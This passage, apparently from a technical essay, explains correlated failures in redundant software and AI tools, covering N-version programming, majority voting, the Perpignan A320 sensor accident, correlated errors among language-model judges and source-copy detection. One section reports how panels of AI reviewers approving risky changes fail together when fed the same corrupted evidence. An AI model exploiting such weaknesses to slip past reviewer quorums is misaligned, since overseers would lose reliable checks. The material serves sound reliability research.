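where E means the average and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The last step follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p². Independence would give p² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it is positive. Versions written without any communication therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, on average, whenever some inputs are harder than others.

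Suppose 1 percent of inputs cause half of all versions to fail and the rest cause no failures. The probability p that a random version fails on a random input is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability p² = 0.000025. Their actual probability of failing together is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. The difference, 0.002475, is the variance of θ, the fraction of versions that fail on a given input.

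In this example, a majority vote among three versions fails on 0.5 percent of all inputs, the same rate as a single version, because on a hard input each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. The table compares this with other patterns of difficulty in which a single version also fails on an average of 0.5 percent of inputs.

| Pattern of difficulty | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails |
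|---|---|---|
| Every input trips 0.5% of versions | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 5% of inputs trip 10% of versions | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1% of inputs trip 50% of versions | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 1 input in 120 trips 60% of versions | 0.30% | 0.54% |

A designer who knows only how often each tool fails can't tell these cases apart. Voting reduces failures 67-fold in the first case but makes them slightly more common in the last.

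Adding versions to a majority vote helps on inputs where fewer than half of the versions fail and hurts on inputs where more than half fail. As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which most versions are wrong, plus half the share on which exactly half are wrong. Even if no input makes half or more of the versions fail, dependence between failures can greatly increase the number of versions needed. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, no input makes more than a tenth of the versions fail, and an average version fails once in 5,000 inputs. Bringing the vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

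An agent's tools take queries as inputs. Three separately built tools for looking up companies may all handle ordinary names well and all do poorly when two firms have the same name. The model describes an average over many possible sets of versions, so a particular pair may do better or worse than that average.

### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, a version from each fails on the same random input with probability

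P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative, so two versions can fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose each method has its own hard 1 percent of inputs, on which half of the versions built by that method fail. If both methods have the same hard inputs, two versions, one from each method, fail together on 0.25 percent of all inputs, as before. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the rate is 0.125 percent. If the hard inputs overlap only by chance, the rate is 0.0025 percent, the same as if the versions failed independently. If they don't overlap at all, the two versions never fail together.

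Mixing methods is also fairly safe in this model, because a mixed pair fails together no more often than same-method pairs do, averaged over the two methods. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, the average of θ_A θ_B is at most halfway between the averages of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair can still fail together more often than a pair made by the better method alone.

Bishop describes a real case of negative dependence. Teams in England, Norway and Finland had written programs to shut down a nuclear reactor, and a follow-up study examined pairs of faults in them. In some pairs, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could never make both programs wrong about the same value at the same time.

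In practice, it is hard to find methods that tend to fail on different inputs. Using different programming languages may not be enough, since a programmer can forget to handle an angle of 180 degrees just as easily in any language. Aircraft designers often go further and use instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. An agent could check a delivery date against both the shop's order record and the courier's tracking data, instead of using two programs to interpret the order record.

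### The experiment repeated with coding agents

AI coding agents have made separate versions of a program easy to produce. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI-written programs (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They combined five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each combination to write one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. The agents received the original specification and 15 worked examples. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

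Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess is smaller than in 1986 but still 29 standard deviations. Using different agents and languages often gave no protection against shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

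Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains them, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. In a flatter triangle, the circle through all three points is larger, sometimes much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

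Ron and colleagues next had each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs vote. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing the geometry mistake and failing on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three that contains at least two of these programs would then fail on all 419. There are 5,406 such groups, and if the other groups almost never fail, the mean over all groups is 131. Voting masks mistakes peculiar to one program, so no group comes close to 10,469 failures, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three members make.

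Much of the drop from 387 to 131 also comes from the one very bad program, which accounts for 218 of the 387. Without it, the mean for single programs would be 173, and if the same pattern held, the mean for groups of three would be about 123. Voting protected well against picking that program by chance but had much less effect on the common mistake.

Having a model rewrite an existing program gives narrower protection. In *Galápagos* (2024), Ron, Gaspar and colleagues used language models to produce 234 variants of 30 real C functions, and a formal equivalence checker confirmed that each variant behaved like the original. Running several variants guards against errors introduced by the compiler, but every variant repeats any mistake in the original's logic.

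### Twelve models and five languages

A single specification with one well-known trap can't show how common such overlaps are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. They left out problems that were very easy or very hard for models, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

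On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of the pairs of faulty programs failed together significantly more often than by chance. The figure rose to 72 percent on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average reliability of a single program was 0.88. A majority vote raised it to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. These gains were only 43 and 44 percent of those expected if the programs had failed independently.

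The choice of model mattered most. The table shows how much of the possible gain a vote among three programs achieved, depending on whether the programs had something in common.

| What the programs share or vary | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 59 percent with three programs and 69 percent with five. Some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing, and one of those pairs did worse when five programs voted. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, and stronger models have since come out. In their data, stronger models had less in common with other models but still tended to repeat their own mistakes.

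The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same reasoning error. They call this an illusion of diversity. A voter can still correct the programs' errors if the same flawed idea causes failures on different inputs.

### One good version or a vote?

Voting helps less when programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but it can still help. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that a vote among three of Knight and Leveson's programs failed 19 times less often, on average, than one program. For NASA's programs, the improvement ranged from 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated.

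An average program is a weak baseline for judging a group. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a program picked at random had a 56 percent chance of never failing, and a random group of three had a 68 percent chance. But anyone who could identify one of the 27 faultless programs could use it alone. All 11 of the accepted Codex programs were faultless, for example, although one problem is too little evidence to prefer Codex in general. Nogueira and colleagues tested a wider set of problems and found that no combination of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which had a reliability of 0.98. They advise measuring the best single model before paying for several.

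Finding the best version can take thousands of tests. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing all of 200 random tests. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure takes about 7,000 tests with known answers. A designer choosing among search engines or price feeds will rarely have that many.

During development, comparing the versions' outputs can partly replace checking them against known answers. On the 419 inputs in Ron and colleagues' experiment, 30 programs would have disagreed with 18, and a person could then have worked out which circle was right. Bishop reports that researchers found 31 of 33 distinct faults when they tested the reactor programs against each other this way. The majority doesn't have to be right, as long as someone investigates the disagreements. Comparison can't reveal a fault when all the versions make the same mistake.

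The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions of a program are a better investment than one excellent version, and that their advantage grows as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for this in Knight and Leveson's data but the opposite trend in NASA's, where voting helped least when the programs were already reliable. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance which trend will hold for a particular system.

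Aircraft makers have also disagreed about whether to use diverse software. Airbus uses it in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

### Products from different suppliers

An agent's designer usually buys or connects to existing tools instead of commissioning several versions of one. The closest evidence comes from off-the-shelf SQL database servers. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004), in *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, collected bug reports for four servers and checked whether each bug also caused a failure in the others. Very few bugs affected two servers, and none affected more than two. Only four would have made two servers return the same wrong result, which comparing their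 outputs can't detect.

This result is much better than those from the experiments with specially written programs. One likely reason is that the products had different internal designs and long separate histories, while Knight and Leveson's students all solved the same short problem from the same document. *Fault tolerance via diversity for off-the-shelf products* (Gashi, Popov and Strigini, 2007) added later releases of two of the servers, and again many of the faults caused failures other than crashes. Comparing two different servers could catch the silent errors among these failures, which an identical backup server would reproduce.

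However, bug reports are weaker evidence than a million random tests. They show how many known bugs two products share, but not how often users run into them. One shared bug in a common type of query could matter more than a hundred separate bugs in rare ones. Reports also cover only errors someone noticed, and users are probably less likely to notice an error when another product gives the same answer.

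If two servers disagree, the agent still has to find out which is right. In *Rephrasing Rules for Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, Gashi and Popov (2006) studied putting the same question to a server in a different form, which is cheaper than adding a third product. For example, an agent that has asked for a count might then ask for the matching records and count them itself. If the two answers from one server differ, at least one of them is wrong, and that server is more likely to be the faulty one.

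How often rephrasing an input avoids a failure depends on the fault. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's 2001 review describes an experiment in which Paul Ammann and John Knight slightly changed inputs that had made the anti-missile programs fail. For some faults the program then always succeeded, while for others it failed again up to 99 percent of the time. Rephrasing is worth trying with an agent's tools because it needs no second supplier. But if the record is wrong, neither rephrasing nor a second server with a copy of the same record can help.

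## When do several tools amount to one source?

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the flight. Within about two minutes both had stuck, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8.

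According to the French investigators' report, which Albright quotes in a case study of the accident, the monitoring system did not warn the crew because both sensors had stuck almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle. The crew later slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to test its automatic stall protection. They waited for it to engage, but the stuck sensors had disabled it, and the aircraft stalled. Because the stall warning sounded at about the right angle, the investigators concluded that sensor 3 was still working. The crew also contributed to the accident by improvising the test at low altitude, although Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet.

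According to Pen Test Partners, a security company, the Airbus A321 compares its three sensors and ignores one that disagrees with the others. In a later incident, two of an A321's sensors stuck at the same wrong reading, so the aircraft ignored the only valid one and automatically began to descend. It was high enough for the pilots to recover. A vote among three sensors tolerates one faulty sensor, but a single cause had disabled two.

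One comparison on the A320 did reveal the fault. The aircraft calculates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from its takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. When the two results no longer matched, the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it. The fuel calculation could not freeze along with the sensors, as a fourth sensor of the same kind might have. Regulators also chose better detection as the remedy. A rule on the US Department of Transportation's website requires certain A319, A320 and A321 aircraft to have flight computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

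### Fault roots

An agent's tools can fail together in the same way if they share a fault root, an upstream source whose failure can corrupt the output of every tool that uses it. Suppose an agent looks up a camera's price through two companies' APIs. If both APIs read the same database and its price is out of date, the agent gets the same wrong price from both. This common-cause failure requires no bug in either API, unlike failures caused by coincident bugs in separately written programs.

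He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose a measure of how exposed a group is to such failures. They study groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky changes to computer systems, but the measure also works for tools that vote on an answer. The designer lists the fault roots and notes which voters each one can reach. Every voter also gets its own root, which represents faults that affect no other voter. The Structural Epistemic Cut is the smallest number of roots that together reach enough voters to decide the vote.

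Suppose five tools report the price, and the harness accepts any price that three of them return. Tools 1, 2 and 3 read database A, tool 4 reads database B and tool 5 reads database C. If database A fails, it can give three tools the same false price, so the cut is one even though there are five tools. If tool 3 switches to a fourth database, A supplies only two tools. At least one other database must then also fail for the harness to accept a false price, so the cut rises to two. If each tool reads a separate database, the cut is three.

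Adding tools cannot raise the cut if the harness still requires only three votes, because tools 1, 2 and 3 can still get a false price accepted, however many others return a different price. He and Yu prove that this holds for any group with a fixed threshold. A designer can easily set the threshold to f + 1 for some assumed f and later add tools without changing it.

Raising the threshold along with the number of tools can help if the new tools have separate roots. Adding four tools, each on its own new database, raises the majority to five of nine. Three of the nine depend on database A, so a false price gets a majority only if A and two other roots fail, and the cut is three. If the four new tools also read database A, seven of the nine depend on it, and the cut is still one.

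These rules change the number of tools an agent needs. If up to f roots may fail and each supplies at most r tools, up to fr tools may be wrong at once. The agent then needs 2fr + 1 tools and must get fr + 1 matching answers. For example, if one database may fail and each database supplies at most two tools, the agent needs five tools instead of three.

The measure depends on knowing the dependency graph, which shows which tools rely on which sources. If the harness accepts a price only when two APIs agree, and both APIs use the same database, the cut is two when the designer lists only the APIs as roots and one when the list includes the database. Discovering a shared source can lower the cut but never raise it. For this reason, He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. This is safe but strict, because an agent with no information about its tools' sources must assume a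 cut of one.

The cut also doesn't account for how likely each root is to fail, so a well-maintained database and a neglected one each count as one root. Even when the cut is high, several tools can make the same mistake by coincidence.

He and Yu tested their ideas in simulations, without live models. In one calculation, a reviewer that reads corrupted evidence approves an unsafe change 94 percent of the time. With a majority vote among three such reviewers, the rate rises to 99 percent, and with seven it rises to 99.96 percent. Each reviewer has a small chance of avoiding the mistake, but the others usually outvote one that does.

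In another simulation, three different models that read the same corrupted evidence approved 96.8 percent of unsafe changes. Three copies of one model that read separate evidence, only one piece of which was corrupted, approved 6.7 percent. The comparison reflects He and Yu's assumptions, including that the copies had no shared weaknesses of their own, but it does show that using different models helps little when they all rely on the same false record. Reviewers with separate evidence also disagreed in 91 percent of faulty cases, compared with 26 percent when they shared evidence, so the harness would more often have had a sign that something was wrong.

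He and Yu also wrote 120 tasks for testing real models. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, but the network traffic and the database's status both show active connections. Three reviewers have a good chance of stopping the deletion if each reads a different one of these sources, but not if they all read the monitoring service.

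### How a shared cause limits voting

A rare shared fault can cause most of a group's errors. Suppose three tools answer yes/no questions and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. A fault in a shared database makes all three wrong on 2 percent of questions, and their errors on the rest are independent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a model of this kind. Let π be the share of questions on which the common cause strikes, and α the total error rate of each tool. The error rate on the remaining questions, α₀, must satisfy

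α = π + (1 − π)α₀.

With α = 0.10 and π = 0.02, α₀ is 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2 percent. On the remaining questions, a majority of three tools is wrong with probability 3α₀² − 2α₀³, or about 1.9 percent. The majority's total error rate is therefore

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.019 ≈ 0.039.

That is 3.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if all errors were independent. The gap grows as the agent adds tools.

| Number of tools | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared cause on 2% of questions |
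|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Adding tools cannot push the error rate below 2 percent if they all use the same database. With seven tools, nearly all remaining errors come from the database, so improving it would help far more than adding two more tools.

Shared causes do even more damage to designs that require all the tools to agree. With the shared cause, all three tools are wrong 2.05 percent of the time, about twenty times the 0.1 percent expected if their errors were independent.

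Moving one of the three tools to a separate database doesn't improve the majority vote. The other two still fail together on 2 percent of questions and outvote the third, as the stuck sensors did on the A321. If the third tool still has an error rate of 10 percent, the majority's error rate rises slightly, from 3.9 to 4.1 percent. This is because the third tool is now usually right when the original database fails, but its vote can't change the result then, and more of its mistakes fall on questions where its vote matters.

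The separate tool is much more useful if the harness accepts only unanimous answers. All three tools are then wrong on about 0.3 percent of questions instead of 2.05 percent, because the separate tool usually disagrees when the database fails, which exposes most of the shared errors. But the agent also gets an answer less often.

### The effective number of votes

A designer who doesn't know the root causes of the tools' faults can still measure the correlation between their errors. The designer gives every tool the same questions, all with known answers, and records a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between two tools' lists is 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if one tool's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

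If k tools have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their effective number of votes is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The formula for the equivalent number of independent tools comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance by k. If each pair of measurements has correlation ρ, averaging divides the variance only by k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], so the group is as informative as that number of independent measurements. The formula gives k when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.39, any number of tools provides at most as much information as about 2.6 independent votes.

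Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth

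9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.18 votes.

The first five judges were already worth 1.96.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for the average judge and 71.8 percent for the best. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have scored about 94 percent. The small gain makes sense for a panel worth about two independent votes, since two equally good independent judges are no more accurate than one if a coin toss settles their disagreements.

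All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9 percent of the time.

Changing how the votes were combined hardly helped. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, even though this method used correct answers to set the weights. Another method, which estimated each judge's reliability from how the judges agreed, lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent. Agreement is a misleading guide to reliability when judges share mistakes. Across four datasets, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

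Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the dataset includes many items on which people disagreed. But the panel's effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. The effective number was 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

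The effective number of votes can also overstate how reliable a group is. In the earlier example with the shared database, the correlation between any two tools is only about 0.18. By the formula, a very large group would be worth 5.4 votes. A majority of five independent tools would be wrong 0.9 percent of the time, yet a majority of the large group is wrong at least 2 percent of the time. The formula gives the correct variance of an average, but not how often a majority is wrong.

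### Models that make the same mistakes

Many of an agent's tools are themselves language models or use one to read documents and write answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

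This weakens the protection that voting gets when wrong tools return different answers, because the models tended to settle on the same false one.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but makes each remaining error more likely to be shared. One explanation is that strong models get the easy questions right and make the same mistakes on the hard ones.

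Choosing models from different companies made little difference to the correlation in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families had a larger effect on correlation but little practical benefit. They compared 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

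A formula explains why the benefit is small. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. A more accurate model may therefore be a better second checker than a less accurate one from another company.

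Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The harness prompts each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are then consistent.

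### When every model is wrong

If every tool gives a wrong answer, a harness that chooses one of their answers must also be wrong. Chen calls the share of questions where this happens the all-wrong rate, β. Neither a vote nor a router, which picks one model for each question, can have an accuracy above 1 − β. The limit doesn't apply to a method that can construct a new answer, for example by averaging two numbers.

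Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, an all-wrong rate of 5.2 percent. A perfect choice among the models' answers would therefore have scored 94.8 percent, about 11 points more than the best single model's 83.6 percent. Because the rate rests on only 17 problems, the true figure could be from 3 to 8 percent. Automatic marking may also have rejected some correct answers, and Chen warns that it can penalise wordy ones.

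In practice, it is hard to come near this ceiling. Chen tried four routers on a smaller group of 15 models, and none reliably beat the best single model. One router, a language model given a summary of each model's strengths, chose the same model for every question. In majority votes among three models, two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Across all 455 possible groups of three, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

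The all-wrong rate depends on the form of the question. On multiple-choice science questions, a group of 52 models was never all wrong in 130 attempts. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, so the ceiling is close to 100 percent. That is little help to a harness that can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

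In a group of three or more tools, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the tools are wrong at once. In the example below, two groups of three tools each answer 100 questions, and the table shows how many questions had each result.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 76 | 74 |
| Exactly one wrong | 18 | 24 |
| Exactly two wrong | 6 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 2 |

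If the errors are spread evenly among the tools, each tool in both groups is wrong on 10 questions and any two tools are both wrong on 2, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But the tools are never all wrong on the same question in group A, while in group B they are all wrong on 2 percent of questions.

The majority vote is wrong on six questions in group A and two in group B, so a simple vote does better with group B, although a perfect router would do better with group A. A designer who knows only the error rates and correlations can't tell which group is which.

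Chen's measurements show the same problem. A standard statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of the 67 models predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.3 percent, less than half the rate Chen observed. Such predictions were accurate for two models but got worse as the group grew. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause, meaning that there are some questions nearly every model gets wrong.

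A designer can instead test the tools on questions with known answers and measure how often they are all wrong on the same question. If that never happens on 300 representative questions, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 questions. The test covers only the causes of failure that are active when it is run, so it will miss a database that goes out of date a month later.

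### Finding copied answers

Tools often repeat each other's information without attribution. A shopping site may copy a competitor's prices, and three search results may all repeat one press release. Database researchers have studied how to detect this from the answers alone. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava, 2009) presents an influential method.

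Agreement on false values is much stronger evidence of copying than agreement on true ones. Two accurate sources will agree on most true values even if neither copies the other, but they are less likely to make the same mistake independently because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

Suppose two price tools each cover 1,000 products and are wrong about 10 percent of them. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about ten products. If each tool picks its wrong price at random from the same ten possibilities, they should give the same wrong price for about one product. If they give the same wrong price for 40 products, one probably copies the other, or both copy a third source. The harness can then give the pair less weight.

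Detecting copies is meant to reveal which values are true, but the method requires knowing which values are false. Dong and colleagues therefore start with an estimate of the true values and use it to estimate how accurate each source is and which sources copy. They then reduce the weight of likely copies, estimate the true values again, and repeat these steps until the results settle.

An agent can look for shared mistakes only if it has a record of many past answers, and a shared database that has never been wrong leaves none to find. Shared mistakes can also have other causes. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two. One model may be based on the other, but the agreement alone can't prove it.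 For voting, the cause matters less than the agreement itself, because the second model adds almost nothing on the questions the first gets wrong.

### Combining measurements that may be copies

A harness can combine measurements safely without detecting whether they are copies. Suppose two services report a river's height as 100 and 102 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If their errors are independent, the average is 101 centimetres with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If both repeat the error of one gauge, the standard deviation of the average is still 2.

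Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how correlated their errors are. As Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, explain, it gives up some information in exchange for an estimate that does not overstate its own precision. For two estimates with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P is given by

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂,

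where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary averaging of independent estimates would add the full values of 1/P₁ and 1/P₂. Here the weights add up to one, so the method can't count the same information twice. In the river example, equal weights give an estimate of 101 with a standard deviation of 2.

For a single number, covariance intersection never gives a smaller uncertainty than the most precise report. It is more useful when the tools measure several quantities at once. If one service locates a ship precisely from north to south and another from east to west, the combined position can be more precise overall than either report. The method prevents double counting, but it assumes that each report states its uncertainty correctly. A service that reports a false value of 150 centimetres with too little uncertainty will still pull the estimate towards that value.

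### When to count a source only once

If several reports come from one source, the obvious rule is to count that source once. Shao and colleagues tested this rule in October 2026, on problems whose correct conclusion they could calculate exactly. Each problem had a hidden yes/no answer and six reports about it, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 percent of the time. Errors in reports from the same source had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The researchers gave the models all of these figures in the prompt and asked for the probability that the answer was "yes".

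The models were then instructed to use only the earliest report from each source. Each model's error was the average squared difference between its stated probability and the exact one. An increase of 0.044 would be substantial, about a third of the error that remains in these problems even with perfect reasoning when the reports are independent.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule perfectly, and their error rose by 0.044 when the reports were independent. The instruction made no difference to them when the reports were exact copies. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give repeated reports too much weight, and the instruction raised its error by 0.030 with independent reports and lowered it by 0.030 with copies. GPT-6 Luna rarely followed the rule but still improved by 0.014 with independent reports, because it had been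 giving the evidence too little weight and the instruction happened to move its answers in the right direction.

How well a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor sign of how useful the instruction is. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note telling the models not to give related reports too much or too little weight. It almost never did noticeable harm, though it sometimes helped less than the strict rule. These results come from small puzzles in which the models had exact information about how the sources were related, whereas an agent reading web pages usually has to guess.

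The strict rule discards evidence whenever reports from one source can be wrong separately. If three APIs read one database, all three repeat any error in it. But an API can also garble a correct record, and agreement among the three makes garbling less likely. Shao and colleagues' problems have the same structure, with a source that may be wrong and reports that may misstate what it says. A correlation of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a source that is right 75 percent of the time and reports that misstate it 20 percent of the time.

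The table shows the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column shows how likely they are to be right if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand.

| Correlation within the source | Worth in independent reports | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

If the three reports are copies, counting only one gives the right confidence, 65 percent, while counting all three in full gives 86 percent, which is far too high. If they are not copies, 65 percent is too cautious. Even a correlation of 0.3 removes nearly two-thirds of the value of the extra reports.

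A better rule is to take a vote among each source's reports, then give the source one vote. If one of the three APIs garbles the database's record, the other two can correct it, but all three together can't outvote two other databases. Shao and colleagues calculated the average squared error of the three rules in their problems, assuming the harness applies each rule exactly.

| Correlation within the source | Count every report | Use the earliest report | Use the source's majority |
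|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

Using the majority report from a source was always at least as good as using its earliest report, and it was better than counting every report unless the reports were fully independent. A harness can take this majority in ordinary code, without using a model to estimate how related the reports are. It still needs a record of which reports share a source. If it wrongly treats three copies of one database as three sources, that database gets three votes.

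## Does cross-checking tools help working agents, and what does it cost?

The methods described so far help an agent only if it calls a second tool, and every extra call uses more resources. RIVA (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few agents that must compare tools before reaching a conclusion. It looks for differences between a running cloud system and its specification. Engineers often describe a cloud system in a specification, and software then builds the system from it. The running system can later drift from the specification, for example when someone opens a network port during an emergency and forgets to close it.

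### How RIVA works

RIVA consists of two LLM agents, a verifier and a tool-generation agent, which share a history of past tool calls. It works as follows:

1. The verifier picks a property from the specification, such as whether node 1 is reachable, and looks it up in the history.
2. If the history contains fewer than K results for that property, the verifier asks the tool-generation agent for another.
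3. The tool-generation agent writes a command that uses a different tool from those already in the history, runs it, and corrects it if the syntax or arguments are wrong.
4. It adds the command, the result and a short interpretation to the history.
5. Once the history contains results from K different tools, the verifier compares them and decides whether the system meets the specification. It may drop a property earlier, but then it can't draw a conclusion about it.

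With K = 2, RIVA might ping node 1 and also send it a message. The design assumes that two tools used for the same check will rarely both be wrong. For example, a configuration change may break a tool that fetches logs through the cluster's management software but not one that reads the log file directly on the machine.

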